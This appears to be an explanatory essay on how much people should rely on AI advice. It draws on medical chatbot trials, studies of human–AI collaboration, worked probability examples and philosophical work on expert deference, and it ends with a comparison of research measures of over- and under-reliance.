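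A co-author of the trial answers in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested how well the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 performs triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Across 960 responses to 60 written cases, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. According to *CARE-Bench*, it also recommended seeing a doctor in 64.8% of the cases that needed only home care.

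These poor results don't settle the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers set up such tests affects how often a model appears to fail. The results also come from a study in which no members of the public took part, so they show the quality of the advice but not what people would have done with it.

The best evidence that a chatbot's design can recover some of the missing information comes from a Google study. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini model. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. In the other four, the model interviewed the user before giving up to five possible diagnoses, and its accuracy was about 28% higher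 on average. Standard questions from medical training, such as where the pain is and when it started, worked about as well as questions the model chose.

Breda and colleagues checked the diagnoses against those that participants said a clinician had given them, so the check depends on participants' memory and on who saw a doctor. Still, the versions were assigned at random, and the result fits the Oxford transcripts. It also fits the advice in *CARE-Bench* that when someone says only "I feel dizzy", a chatbot should ask for the missing details and add a brief safety precaution instead of giving a long answer that covers every possibility.

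In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), users of the Google Health app prepared for a doctor's appointment with either a plain chatbot or one that led them through set steps. More people felt prepared and sure of what to ask after using the structured version, and clinicians rated both about equally safe.

Having the model interview members of the public can reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial. But neither Google study measured whether people chose the right care afterwards, so the second loss, in which users overlook a correct answer, may be as large as it was in 2024.

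The Oxford trial is also limited as evidence about real illness, because it paid participants £2.25 to imagine symptoms described in written scenarios. People in real pain can say where it hurts without consulting a script, which should help, but they may be too frightened to read a long reply carefully.

### Doctors lose less of the advice

The first well-known test of clinicians using a language model was discouraging, even though clinicians should avoid much of what went wrong in the Oxford trial because they know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of possible diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 study, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources,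 a difference that could easily be chance. The model, GPT-4, scored 92% by itself, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial with 70 clinicians, changed how doctor and model worked together. Each assessed the case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first averaged 82%, and those with traditional resources averaged 75%. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than either group that used it.

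Participants using the model scored 16 points below the model alone in the first trial and 5 to 8 points below it in the second. The trials used different cases and scoring, so this is only a rough sign that the gap has narrowed, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the procedure. The procedure probably helped, since a doctor who reads a list of disagreements can't overlook the model's suggestion as the Oxford participants did.

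Results from rheumatology, the treatment of joint and autoimmune diseases, are mixed. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those using a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students using the model got the diagnosis right and none of the control group did. But RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification for medical use, saved time in a trial without improving accuracy. The students knew enough to describe a case properly and had a lot of room to improve, which may be why their result is so much better than those of the Oxford participants and practising doctors.

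Across studies, language models help physicians slightly. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that assistance improved diagnostic accuracy by a Hedges' *g* of 0.20. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average physician with a language model would outscore about 58% of physicians without one. A second review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone, and described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

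### When people and AI do better together

The same pattern appears well beyond medicine. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. They asked whether a person with AI does better than the person alone, and whether the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the first kind of improvement "human augmentation" and the second "human–AI synergy".

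In the experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone (augmentation, *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (the opposite of synergy, *g* = −0.23). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a decision task in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. The people gained 14 percentage points from the advice and would have gained 18 by following it every time.

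According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a person and an AI working together usually did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI. When the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. Working together also tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on creating content such as text.

A strong system is hard to improve on partly because it leaves few mistakes to correct. Suppose a system sorts 100 headaches into "urgent" and "can wait" and gets 90 right. A user who overrules it 20 times can correct at most ten mistakes and must spoil at least ten right answers, so the user breaks even at best. If the system had been right only 60 times, overruling it 20 times could have corrected 20 mistakes. As systems improve, users have to overrule them less often and more accurately to improve on their advice.

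A person and an expert system can make better decisions together than either would alone when they make different mistakes. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports on a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which clinicians did better on some complex cases, leading models did better on others, and physicians' input improved the models' diagnoses.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review that adds new studies as they appear, suggests that the losses have persisted. It is a much larger update from Vaccaro and colleagues, who had earlier found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, raising the possibility that the losses were fading. Across 1,955 results in the update, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the pairs did worse than the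 better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35. The margin of error, 0.18 to 0.52, includes the 2024 figure, so the losses have not necessarily grown. Results varied enormously between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

The Oxford participants who used chatbots did no better than the control group, which is a worse result than these averages would suggest. One reason may be that the control group could use search engines and the health service's website. Another may be that in most earlier experiments, as Ibrahim and colleagues noted, the system predicted a single label. A participant who sees one label doesn't have to choose among several suggestions, and if the system reads the case directly, the participant can't forget to mention a symptom.

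A comparison with the model alone has little practical meaning for the woman with the headache. The chatbot has only what she types about her symptoms, so she could not have got the 95% that models reached with a doctor's full description. She can choose between a chatbot, a search engine and a telephone call to a nurse.

A hospital that can give a model complete records could use it without a physician's review. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, warns that a physician's supervision may sometimes make such a system less accurate. On accuracy alone, the hospital should keep the review if its doctors correct more errors than they introduce, which it can find out only by testing the model with and without them.

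## How much weight does a system's advice deserve?

A hospital can run a trial to find out whether its doctors improve on a model's advice, but a user with a single answer has to decide immediately what to do with it. How much weight the answer deserves depends on how often the user and the system are each right, and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. A user who knew all this could calculate the weight. Few do, but rough figures are often enough.

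### When the user and the system disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as "urgent" and "can wait", that are equally likely beforehand. The user gets such questions right 70% of the time and the system 85%. Their errors are independent, meaning the user is right just as often when the system is wrong as when it is right.

Out of 1,000 questions, both will be right on 595 (0.70 × 0.85) and both wrong on 45 (0.30 × 0.15). The system alone will be right on 255 and the user alone on 105. They therefore disagree on 360 questions, and the system is right on 255 of those, or about 71%. If u is the user's chance of being right and s is the system's, the general formula for a disagreement is:

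Chance that the system is right = s(1 − u) / [s(1 − u) + u(1 − s)]

When the user and the system disagree, the user should switch to the system's answer, but with less confidence than its 85% record would justify, because the disagreement is some evidence against the advice. When they agree, they are right 595 times out of 640, or 93%.

A user who switches to the system's answer whenever they disagree is right 85% of the time, exactly as often as the system. Comparing their own opinion with the system's helps them judge how sure to be, but it doesn't make their final answers more accurate than the system's. To do better than the system, they need to know which questions they judge unusually well.

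Suppose the system is right 85% of the time, and the user is 90% sure of their answer to this question and is right nine times out of ten when they feel this sure. The chance that the system is right and the user wrong is 0.10 × 0.85, or 0.085, and the chance of the reverse is 0.90 × 0.15, or 0.135. When exactly one of them is right, it is the system in only 0.085/0.22 of cases, about 39%, so the user should keep their own answer. The break-even point is a confidence of 85%, the same as the system's accuracy.

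Users gain something from having good reason to be confident in an answer, though less than they might hope. Suppose the user's 70% average comes from two equal groups of questions, and they are right 90% of the time in the first and guessing in the second. If they keep their own answers in the first group and follow the system, which is right 85% of the time, in the second, they will be right 87.5% of the time overall. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this kind of comparison in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* to work out how much a person and a system could gain from each other. Their baseline is the score of the better of the two alone, here the system's 85%. Their benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational person who chooses between the two answers case by case, here 87.5%. The difference of 2.5 points is the most that the user's judgement can add.

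Overconfidence can easily erase that gain. If the user feels 90% sure on half the questions but is right on only 75% of those, keeping their own answers there lowers their overall accuracy to 80%, which is worse than following the system every time.

### Why one's own reasoning gets no bonus

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Elga (2007) argues that when people find out that an adviser disagrees with them, they should be as confident of being right as they would have been before they worked through the question, had they been told only that such a disagreement would arise. In the first example above, that is 29%, even if the user has thought the question through and believes they can see that their answer is correct.

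Elga imagines two friends who believe they are equally good at seeing which horse has won a race. They disagree about a long series of races and never learn the results. If one friend could reasonably be 70% sure of being right each time, that friend would end up almost certain of being the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements. Elga finds this absurd, and the same mistake is easy to make with a chatbot. A user who assumes the chatbot is wrong whenever it contradicts them will soon believe it has made many errors, without having checked any of them.

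The circumstances of a disagreement affect how much weight each answer deserves. Two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably stick with $28, even if the two are usually equally good at arithmetic, because a person whose answer looks wildly wrong has usually made a mistake. Similarly, a user who knows that a system calculates badly can give its arithmetic less weight than its explanations. A user's feeling of being 90% sure also counts, and how much weight it deserves depends on how often they have been right when they felt that sure.

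### Averaging two estimates

When a question has a numerical answer, the user can combine their own estimate with the system's instead of choosing one. Suppose a man with diabetes estimates that a meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, and an app estimates 90. Neither tends to guess too high or too low. The standard deviation of their errors, roughly the typical size of an error, is 20 grams for the man and 10 grams for the app.

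If the weight on the advice is w, his final estimate is (1 − w) times his own figure plus w times the app's. When the errors are independent, the variance of the final estimate's error (the standard deviation squared) is:

(1 − w)² × 400 + w² × 100

This is smallest when 800(1 − w) = 200w, which gives w = 400/500, or 0.8. In general, the best weight on the advice is the variance of the user's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. The man should move four-fifths of the way from 60 to 90, to 84 grams.

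The typical error of the combined estimate is 8.9 grams, a little smaller than the app's 10. So the man's estimate helps, even though he is much less accurate than the app and cannot tell when he is right. It helps because, with numbers, an error in one direction can partly cancel an error in the other. This was impossible with two options because there was no answer between them.

He doesn't need to get the weight exactly right. Any weight between 0.6 and 1 gives a typical error of 10 grams or less, so he loses little by accepting the app's figure. Splitting the difference gives an error of 11.2 grams, which is worse than the app by itself, and moving only 30% of the way gives an error of 14.3 grams.

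The calculation assumes that neither the man's estimates nor the app's are consistently biased. If he knows that the app is usually 15 grams too high, he should subtract 15 before averaging. If he suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction, he should treat the app as less precise than its scatter suggests. A possible bias of about 10 grams either way would double the app's variance to 200 and lower its best weight to 400/600, or 0.67.

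### When both make the same mistakes

The man and the app may both underestimate a meal because neither can see the sugar in the sauce. Their errors are then correlated, and averaging removes less of them. If u and s now stand for the standard deviations of the user's and the system's errors, and r for the correlation between them, the best weight on the advice is:

w = (u² − r·u·s) / (u² + s² − 2r·u·s)

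With a correlation of 0.5, the weight on the app's figure is (400 − 100) / (500 − 200) = 1. The man should use the app's figure unchanged, because his own adds no useful information.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the advice | Typical error of the result (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 8.9 |

The weight in the last row is above 1, which means that the best estimate lies beyond the advice, on the far side from the user's own figure. When errors are strongly correlated, whatever misled the app has probably misled the man even more, so his estimate of 60 grams against the app's 90 suggests that both are too low, and the formula gives 100. Going beyond the advice is unwise in practice, because it works only if the correlation really is that high, and a user has no good way of measuring it. The more useful result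 is that once the correlation reaches the ratio of the system's typical error to the user's, here 10/20, the user has no reason to pull the estimate back towards their own.

Correlation has a similar effect on questions with two options. Suppose the user and the system in the first example are both wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions instead of 45, while their overall accuracy stays the same. The system is then right in 80% of disagreements, up from 71%, so the user has even more reason to follow it. But when they agree, they are right only 87% of the time, down from 93%.

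When someone consults a chatbot about their own symptoms, its errors are likely to be correlated with theirs, because it gets its facts from them. If the woman with the headache doesn't realise that its sudden onset matters, she will probably both judge the headache harmless and leave the onset out of her message. The chatbot's agreement would then reassure her far more than it should.

A second adviser can also add less than it seems to. *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip's survey of the philosophical literature, cites Alvin Goldman's point that a source that repeats another without using its own judgement adds no evidence. Jennifer Lackey replies that human experts usually do some checking before they pass on a colleague's view. A second chatbot that draws on the same web page as the first may do no such checking.

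### What a mistake costs

So far every error has counted the same. For the woman with the headache, a needless trip to hospital would waste a night, while staying at home with bleeding in the brain could kill her. Suppose she considers a missed emergency 50 times as bad as a needless trip. She should then go whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

The assumption that half of all headaches are emergencies is also unrealistic. Suppose that one in ten is, among people worried enough to ask, and that she still judges 70% of each kind correctly and the system 85%. A thousand such headaches would divide up as follows.

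| System's answer | Her own answer | Headaches | Chance of an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent | 100 | 59.5% |
| Urgent | Can wait | 120 | 21% |
| Can wait | Urgent | 240 | 4.4% |
| Can wait | Can wait | 540 | 0.8% |

She should go to hospital in the first three rows, even though the system's "can wait" is right more than 95% of the time in the third. The stakes change how sure she needs to be before staying at home, but they don't change how reliable the system is.

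If she followed the system, 15 emergencies would go untreated and 135 trips would be wasted, for a total harm equal to 885 wasted trips. If she went whenever she or the system rated the headache urgent, the total would fall to about 590. She would be much better off, even though her decisions would match the true urgency of the case only 63% of the time, compared with 85% for the system.

The advice is valuable here because it sometimes lets her stay at home. Without it, there would be a 4.5% chance of an emergency even when she judged that the headache could wait, so she would have to go every time, for a loss of 900. If she considered a missed emergency 500 times as bad as a wasted trip, she should go even when both she and the system judge that the headache can wait, so consulting the system would be pointless.

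Guo and colleagues define a rational decision-maker as one who chooses whichever answer has the better expected payoff. They object to just counting how often people accept wrong advice, partly because such a count treats all errors alike. When two answers have nearly equal expected payoffs, a user who picks the worse one loses very little on average.

A third choice is to check the advice, which is worth paying for only if the answer might change what the user does. In the first example, with equal odds, if a wrong answer in either direction would cost £1,000, a user who follows the system after a disagreement has a 29% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of £292. After an agreement, the expected loss is £70. It would be worth paying up to those amounts for a check that settled the matter for certain, so an adviser who charged £150 would be worth hiring after a disagreement but not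 after an agreement. A less reliable check would be worth less. When a mistake would cost only a few pounds, the user might as well take the advice without checking it.

### Adopting an adviser's view whole

When a weather forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, most people take the chance to be 60% rather than averaging the forecast with their own estimate. Philosophers call this deference, and Elga calls an adviser treated this way an "expert". Formally, a person defers to an expert when the person's probability for a claim, given that the expert's probability is x, is also x.

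*Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) connects deference to calibration. If it rains on 60% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 60% chance, anyone who knows this and has no other information should adopt the forecaster's figure. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but laypeople seldom know in which direction the experts err, so they will usually do better by deferring than by keeping an uninformed guess.

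In principle, a user could treat the forecast as evidence and calculate how much it should change their opinion. Roussos imagines somebody whose weather app shows a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. To do the calculation, they would need prior opinions about hurricanes in London and about how likely the app was to show exactly 30%, or any other forecast it might make. No real person has these opinions, so Roussos proposes deference as a simpler rule that people can follow.

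*Deference done better* defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision on the basis of their opinions instead of one's own. This standard is demanding because it covers every decision that depends on those opinions, including the ones where a mistake would be a disaster. But the user defers only about what is likely to be true, and still decides how bad each outcome would be. Worsnip makes a similar point about human experts. An epidemiologist can estimate the risk of catching a virus but has no special authority on how to weigh that risk against loneliness.

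### More evidence or better judgement

Whether to adopt an adviser's view unchanged depends on why the adviser is worth listening to. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, a paper on how beliefs should follow objective chances, the philosopher Ned Hall (2004) distinguishes two kinds of expert. A "database-expert" has more information than other people, while an "analyst-expert" is better at working out what the information means. In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) uses an eyewitness to a crime as an example of a database-expert and a good advice columnist as an example of an analyst-expert. The columnist knows less about the reader's mother-in-law than the reader does but is better at judging what to do about her.

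A user can adopt a database-expert's opinion as it is, unless the user happens to know something relevant that the expert doesn't. Users normally do know something relevant that an analyst-expert doesn't, so Briggs's rule is to adopt the opinion the analyst would hold given all of the user's evidence.

Elga calls an adviser treated in this second way a "guru". In Elga's example, a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that Elga has been seeding the clouds. Elga would be foolish to accept the 5%, but also to ignore the forecaster, who knows far more about weather. Elga should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding.

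A weather app that draws on satellite data is mainly a database-expert, because it has information that someone looking out of a window lacks. A chatbot asked about a headache is closer to an analyst-expert. It may be better than the person asking at interpreting symptoms, but it knows only the ones she has typed. She should defer to the answer it would give if it knew everything she does. She can get closer to that answer by telling it more, which is harder to do with a newspaper columnist. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o gave the more urgent advice to the user who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly.

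Elga thinks it is rarely right to defer completely, even to a guru. If a trusted forecaster predicts snow, one should expect snow, but if she predicts a rain of eggplants, one should conclude that something has gone wrong with her. One also can't be certain of having picked a good adviser.

### Should the user's own reasons count at all?

Worsnip describes a "strong view", held by Linda Zagzebski and other philosophers, that people who lack expertise should set aside their own judgement and believe what identifiable experts tell them. Its defenders concede that an ideal reasoner might give their own assessment a little weight, but argue that real people are overconfident and would give it too much, so they do better to give it none.

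The formula for averaging shows how strong this argument can be. If a user's typical error were 100 and the system's 10, the best weight on the advice would be 0.99, and including the user's own estimate would reduce the typical error only from 10 to 9.95. A user who overrated themselves and gave both estimates equal weight would have a typical error of about 50. Since the possible gain from averaging is so much smaller than the possible loss, it is sensible to adopt the system's figure unchanged. Worsnip finds the strong view most plausible for people who are not competent to assess the evidence at all, such as someone without training who tries to work out the causes of climate change from the raw data.

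The argument is weaker when the user's typical error is 20, the system's is 10, and the errors are independent, because the user's own estimate then improves accuracy by about a tenth and the user has a wide margin for error in choosing the weight. Lackey also objects that if expert testimony replaced all of a person's own reasons, they would have no grounds for rejecting an absurd claim, such as a forecast of eggplants. Worsnip replies that this objection applies more strongly to a single expert than to a broad consensus, since a large majority of genuine experts is unlikely to endorse anything absurd. By that reasoning, it applies more strongly to deferring to a single chatbot than to deferring to the medical literature it learned from.

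Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI systems and rejects the strong view for them. One reason is that a system's good record may lead users to wrongly assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange also points out that AI systems lack some of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human expert is beyond their expertise. Lange prefers the view that users should add the system's output to their own reasons rather than replace them with it.

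In practice, Lange's rule is closer to the strong view than this suggests. Users should defer to a system that is known to be better than they are, unless one of four things is true:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has reasons of their own that the system plausibly didn't consider

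The list is good, but it presents each consideration as all-or-nothing, and the calculations above suggest that most of them come in degrees. A recurring error might justify lowering the advice's weight from 0.8 to 0.6 without justifying a return to one's own guess.

The third exception raises a problem. Suppose the woman would accept a probability from either the chatbot or a nurse if she heard only one of them, and plans to take the midpoint if they differ. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson, 2026) explains a proof by Dmitri Gallow that this plan is inconsistent, as is any other average with fixed weights. If the chatbot's figure is 60%, hers must also be 60% until she hears from the nurse. Since she will then take the midpoint, she must expect the nurse's figure to be 60% on average. The same reasoning applies if she hears from the nurse first, and both requirements can be met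 only if the two advisers never differ.

The listener therefore has to weight the advisers according to what they tell her. In one of Weatherson's examples, one adviser knows everything the other does and a bit more, but the listener can't tell which one knows more. The adviser whose probability is further from 50% is then more likely to be better informed, and deserves more weight. This holds only if the advisers' probabilities accurately reflect their evidence. The same rule would give too much weight to a chatbot that sounds certain about everything.

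### The broken leg

Psychologists have known about the last exception on Lange's list since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl imagined a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the formula's prediction, because fractures are too rare for the formula's makers to have included them.

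The example shows that a user can be right to overrule a system that is far more accurate than they are. But it is easy to overapply, because almost any case has some unusual feature that can be mistaken for a broken leg. Suppose a system is right on 85% of ordinary two-option questions but always wrong when there is a genuine broken leg. Overruling it for a genuine broken leg corrects a mistake, but overruling it in an ordinary case lowers the user's chance of being right from 85% to 15%. Overruling therefore improves the user's accuracy only if more than about 41% of the exceptions they see are genuine. If 2% of cases are genuine exceptions and the user overrules the system in those and in another 8%, they get 3.6 fewer answers right per hundred cases than if they had always followed it.

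Research suggests that professionals depart from statistical predictions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies of clinicians in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that those who could override a statistical prediction made more bad changes than good ones. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found something similar in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse employees on average. Some of those managers must have known something useful that the test had missed, but not often enough to make up for their mistakes.

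These findings may not carry over fully to a person using a chatbot at home. The clinicians and managers were overruling tools that had all the standard information about each case. A chatbot has only what the user thought to type, which was often incomplete in the Oxford trial, so it probably lacks relevant facts much more often. But the user may not recognise which facts are relevant. A broken leg obviously rules out a trip to the cinema, but the woman may not know that the speed at which her headache began is just as decisive.

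A user who suspects a broken leg can often test the suspicion by telling the system the fact and asking again. If the advice changes for a sensible reason, the fact probably mattered. If the advice stays the same and the reply explains why the fact makes no difference, the user has less reason to overrule it. The test can fail because extra detail can also mislead a model, as happened in the Oxford trial. When the fact is as obvious as a leg in plaster, the user can overrule the advice even if the system doesn't change it.

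## How can one tell whether a user relies too much?

Researchers judge whether users give a system's advice too much weight by comparing what users did with what they should have done. Experiments record a user's first answer, the system's advice and the user's final answer. Researchers have built many measures from these records, and the same user can appear to rely too much on advice by one measure and too little by another.

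### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the system's. It doesn't require the user's answer before seeing the advice, so a hospital could calculate it from ordinary records. But it includes cases in which the user would have given the same answer without advice. If a doctor and a system independently reach different conclusions about 100 of 400 patients, the doctor will agree with the system 75% of the time even if she ignores its advice.

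*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in experiments with clinicians. The clinicians' final diagnoses matched the system's advice in 79% of cases, but they had changed their minds to match it in only 7%.

The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer, so it leaves out cases where the two agreed from the start. The doctor who ignores the system scores 0%, and one who switches on 60 of the 100 disputed patients scores 60%. This is a better measure of influence, but it doesn't show whether the 60 switches corrected mistakes or introduced them. It also misses the effect of advice that confirms what the user already thought. For example, a doctor who was going to order another test may decide not to once the system agrees with the diagnosis.

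### Weight on advice

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a user moves:

Weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose someone expects a month's heating to cost £100, a system predicts £140, and they settle on £110. They have moved £10 out of a possible £40, so the weight on advice is 0.25.

The vertical bars in the formula remove minus signs, so a person who reacts to the same advice by lowering their estimate to £90 also scores 0.25, despite moving away from it. Without the bars, that person would score −0.25. The formula is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. If the two differ by only a pound or two, a small change of mind can produce a very large weight. Averages can also mislead, because a group's mean is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway towards the advice, but also if half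 adopt it and half ignore it.

Whether a weight of 0.25 is too high or too low also depends on how accurate the user is compared with the system. By the formula for averaging two estimates, 0.25 is right for a user whose typical error is about 58% of the system's, if their errors are independent. The man who was counting carbohydrates should have given his app a weight of 0.8, so 0.25 would be far too low for him.

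### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

When researchers know the correct answers, they usually measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that users accept, and under-reliance as the share of right recommendations that users reject. They need both measures because a user who accepts every recommendation would score perfectly on under-reliance.

In their simplest form, these rates have the same flaw as the agreement rate. A user who was already wrong and then received wrong advice counts as having over-relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore use only cases in which the advice could have made a difference. Their "relative AI reliance" is how often users switched when they began wrong and the system was right. Their "relative self-reliance" is how often users kept their answer when they began right and the system was wrong.

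Suppose a user switches to the system's answer in 30 of the 40 cases where they should (75%), and keeps their own answer in 12 of the 20 cases where they should (60%). This user follows right advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time, so they have some ability to tell the two apart. Someone who followed both equally often would have none. The two scores don't show whether the user would have done better to follow the system more or less often overall.

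### The problem of hindsight

These rates assume a demanding standard. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that to complement a system, a person must follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct. Guo and colleagues object that nobody can apply this rule when deciding. A user who rightly follows a good system every time, like the one whose system answered 95 of 100 questions correctly, will still accept some errors, and those decisions look like over-reliance only in hindsight.

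The standard can also mislead researchers about whether users rely on a system too much or too little. Suppose a user and a system disagree on 200 two-option questions, and the system is right on 180 of them. The user follows it on 190 and overrules it on ten chosen at random. On average, this user will get 172 questions right, eight fewer than by always following the system, which suggests too little reliance. But the user will also accept 19 wrong recommendations and reject only nine right ones, so a designer who counts mistakes might conclude that the main problem is over-reliance and make users more sceptical. Guo and colleagues point to published studies with this kind of contradiction, in which people did worse than the system alone but most of their losses came from accepting its errors.

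### How much, and on which cases?

Guo and colleagues propose measures that separate how often a person follows a system from how well they choose when to follow it. Their rational baseline is again the score of the better of the two alone, and their rational benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational person who chooses between them case by case. They add three measures:

- The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the user follows the system.
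- **Reliance loss** is the benchmark minus the best score possible at the user's actual reliance level, divided by the benchmark minus the baseline.
- **Discrimination loss** is the best score possible at the user's reliance level minus the user's actual score, divided by the same amount.

A user over-relies, on this account, if their reliance level is higher than that of the rational decision-maker who achieves the benchmark.

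Suppose a nurse and an expert system disagree about whether the skin in each of 100 photographs needs treatment. Fifty photographs are sharp and fifty are blurred. The system is right about 45 of the sharp ones and 20 of the blurred ones. Because there are only two options, the nurse is right about the other five sharp ones and 30 blurred ones.

Always following the system gives 65 right answers and never following it gives 35, so the baseline is the higher figure, 65. Following it only on sharp photographs gives 45 right answers on those and 30 on the rest, so the benchmark is 75 and the ideal reliance level is 50%. A nurse who follows this ideal policy will still accept five wrong recommendations and reject 20 right ones. Simply counting these would give 25 mistakes, even though no other policy based on sharpness would do better.

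| What the nurse does | Reliance level | Right answers | Best possible at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the system on sharp photographs only | 50% | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 65 | 65 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follows it in 80% of cases, at random | 80% | 59 | 69 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Follows it in half the cases, at random | 50% | 50 | 75 | 0 | 2.5 |

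The nurse in the last row relies on the system the right amount but gets only 50 answers right. The whole loss of 25 answers comes from poor discrimination, because the nurse follows the system on the wrong photographs. Dividing 25 by the ten-point gap between benchmark and baseline gives 2.5. Any total above 1 means the user would have done better with a fixed policy.

The ideal amount of reliance here applies only to someone who can use the difference between sharp and blurred photographs. If the nurse in the last row can't learn to do so, the best policy is to follow the system every time, which would raise the score from 50 to 65. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, the nurse would then be over-relying, at 100% against an ideal of 50%. That fairly describes what a better-informed nurse could improve, but it is a poor reason to tell this one to be more sceptical. If this nurse went from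 always following the system to overruling it at random in a fifth of cases, the number of right answers would drop from 65 to 59.

### What the measures change

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, and the distinction changed how they interpreted each one. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the system's advice did not improve their results, and Bansal's team suspected that explanations made people rely on it too much. The participants did follow the system more often than was ideal, but this lowered their results only slightly. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so advice to trust the system less would not have helped much.

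Lai and Tan (2019) had people identify fake hotel reviews. The system was so much better at this than the participants that choosing perfectly between its answer and their own in each case would barely have improved on always following the system. Experiments like this therefore can't show whether people are good at combining their judgement with a system's.

The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's prediction, while others saw it immediately. Those who answered first lost less by relying on the system too much or too little, but slightly more by failing to tell cases apart. Most measures of reliance require people to answer first, which seems to change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

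The benchmark can also be hard to estimate, because it depends on how finely researchers sort the cases. If they sort the nurse's photographs only by sharpness, the benchmark is 75. If they sort by so many features that every photograph is its own type, the system is either right or wrong about each type, and the benchmark rises to 100. Users are then held again to the impossible standard of following advice if and only if it is correct. Guo and colleagues recognised this danger and checked their conclusions by grouping similar cases together. Their framework also covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit numerical estimates, where the best answer often lies between the user's and the system's.

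### One outcome, several labels

Researchers have not settled on a common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used the traditional rates of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" scheme, which assesses whether the technology's influence helps or harms people. The same events can have quite different names under these approaches.

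| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

In the second row, good advice has corrected a mistake, yet the dominance scheme still classifies this as "over-reliance". Two papers can therefore report different rates of over-reliance even when their participants behaved identically.

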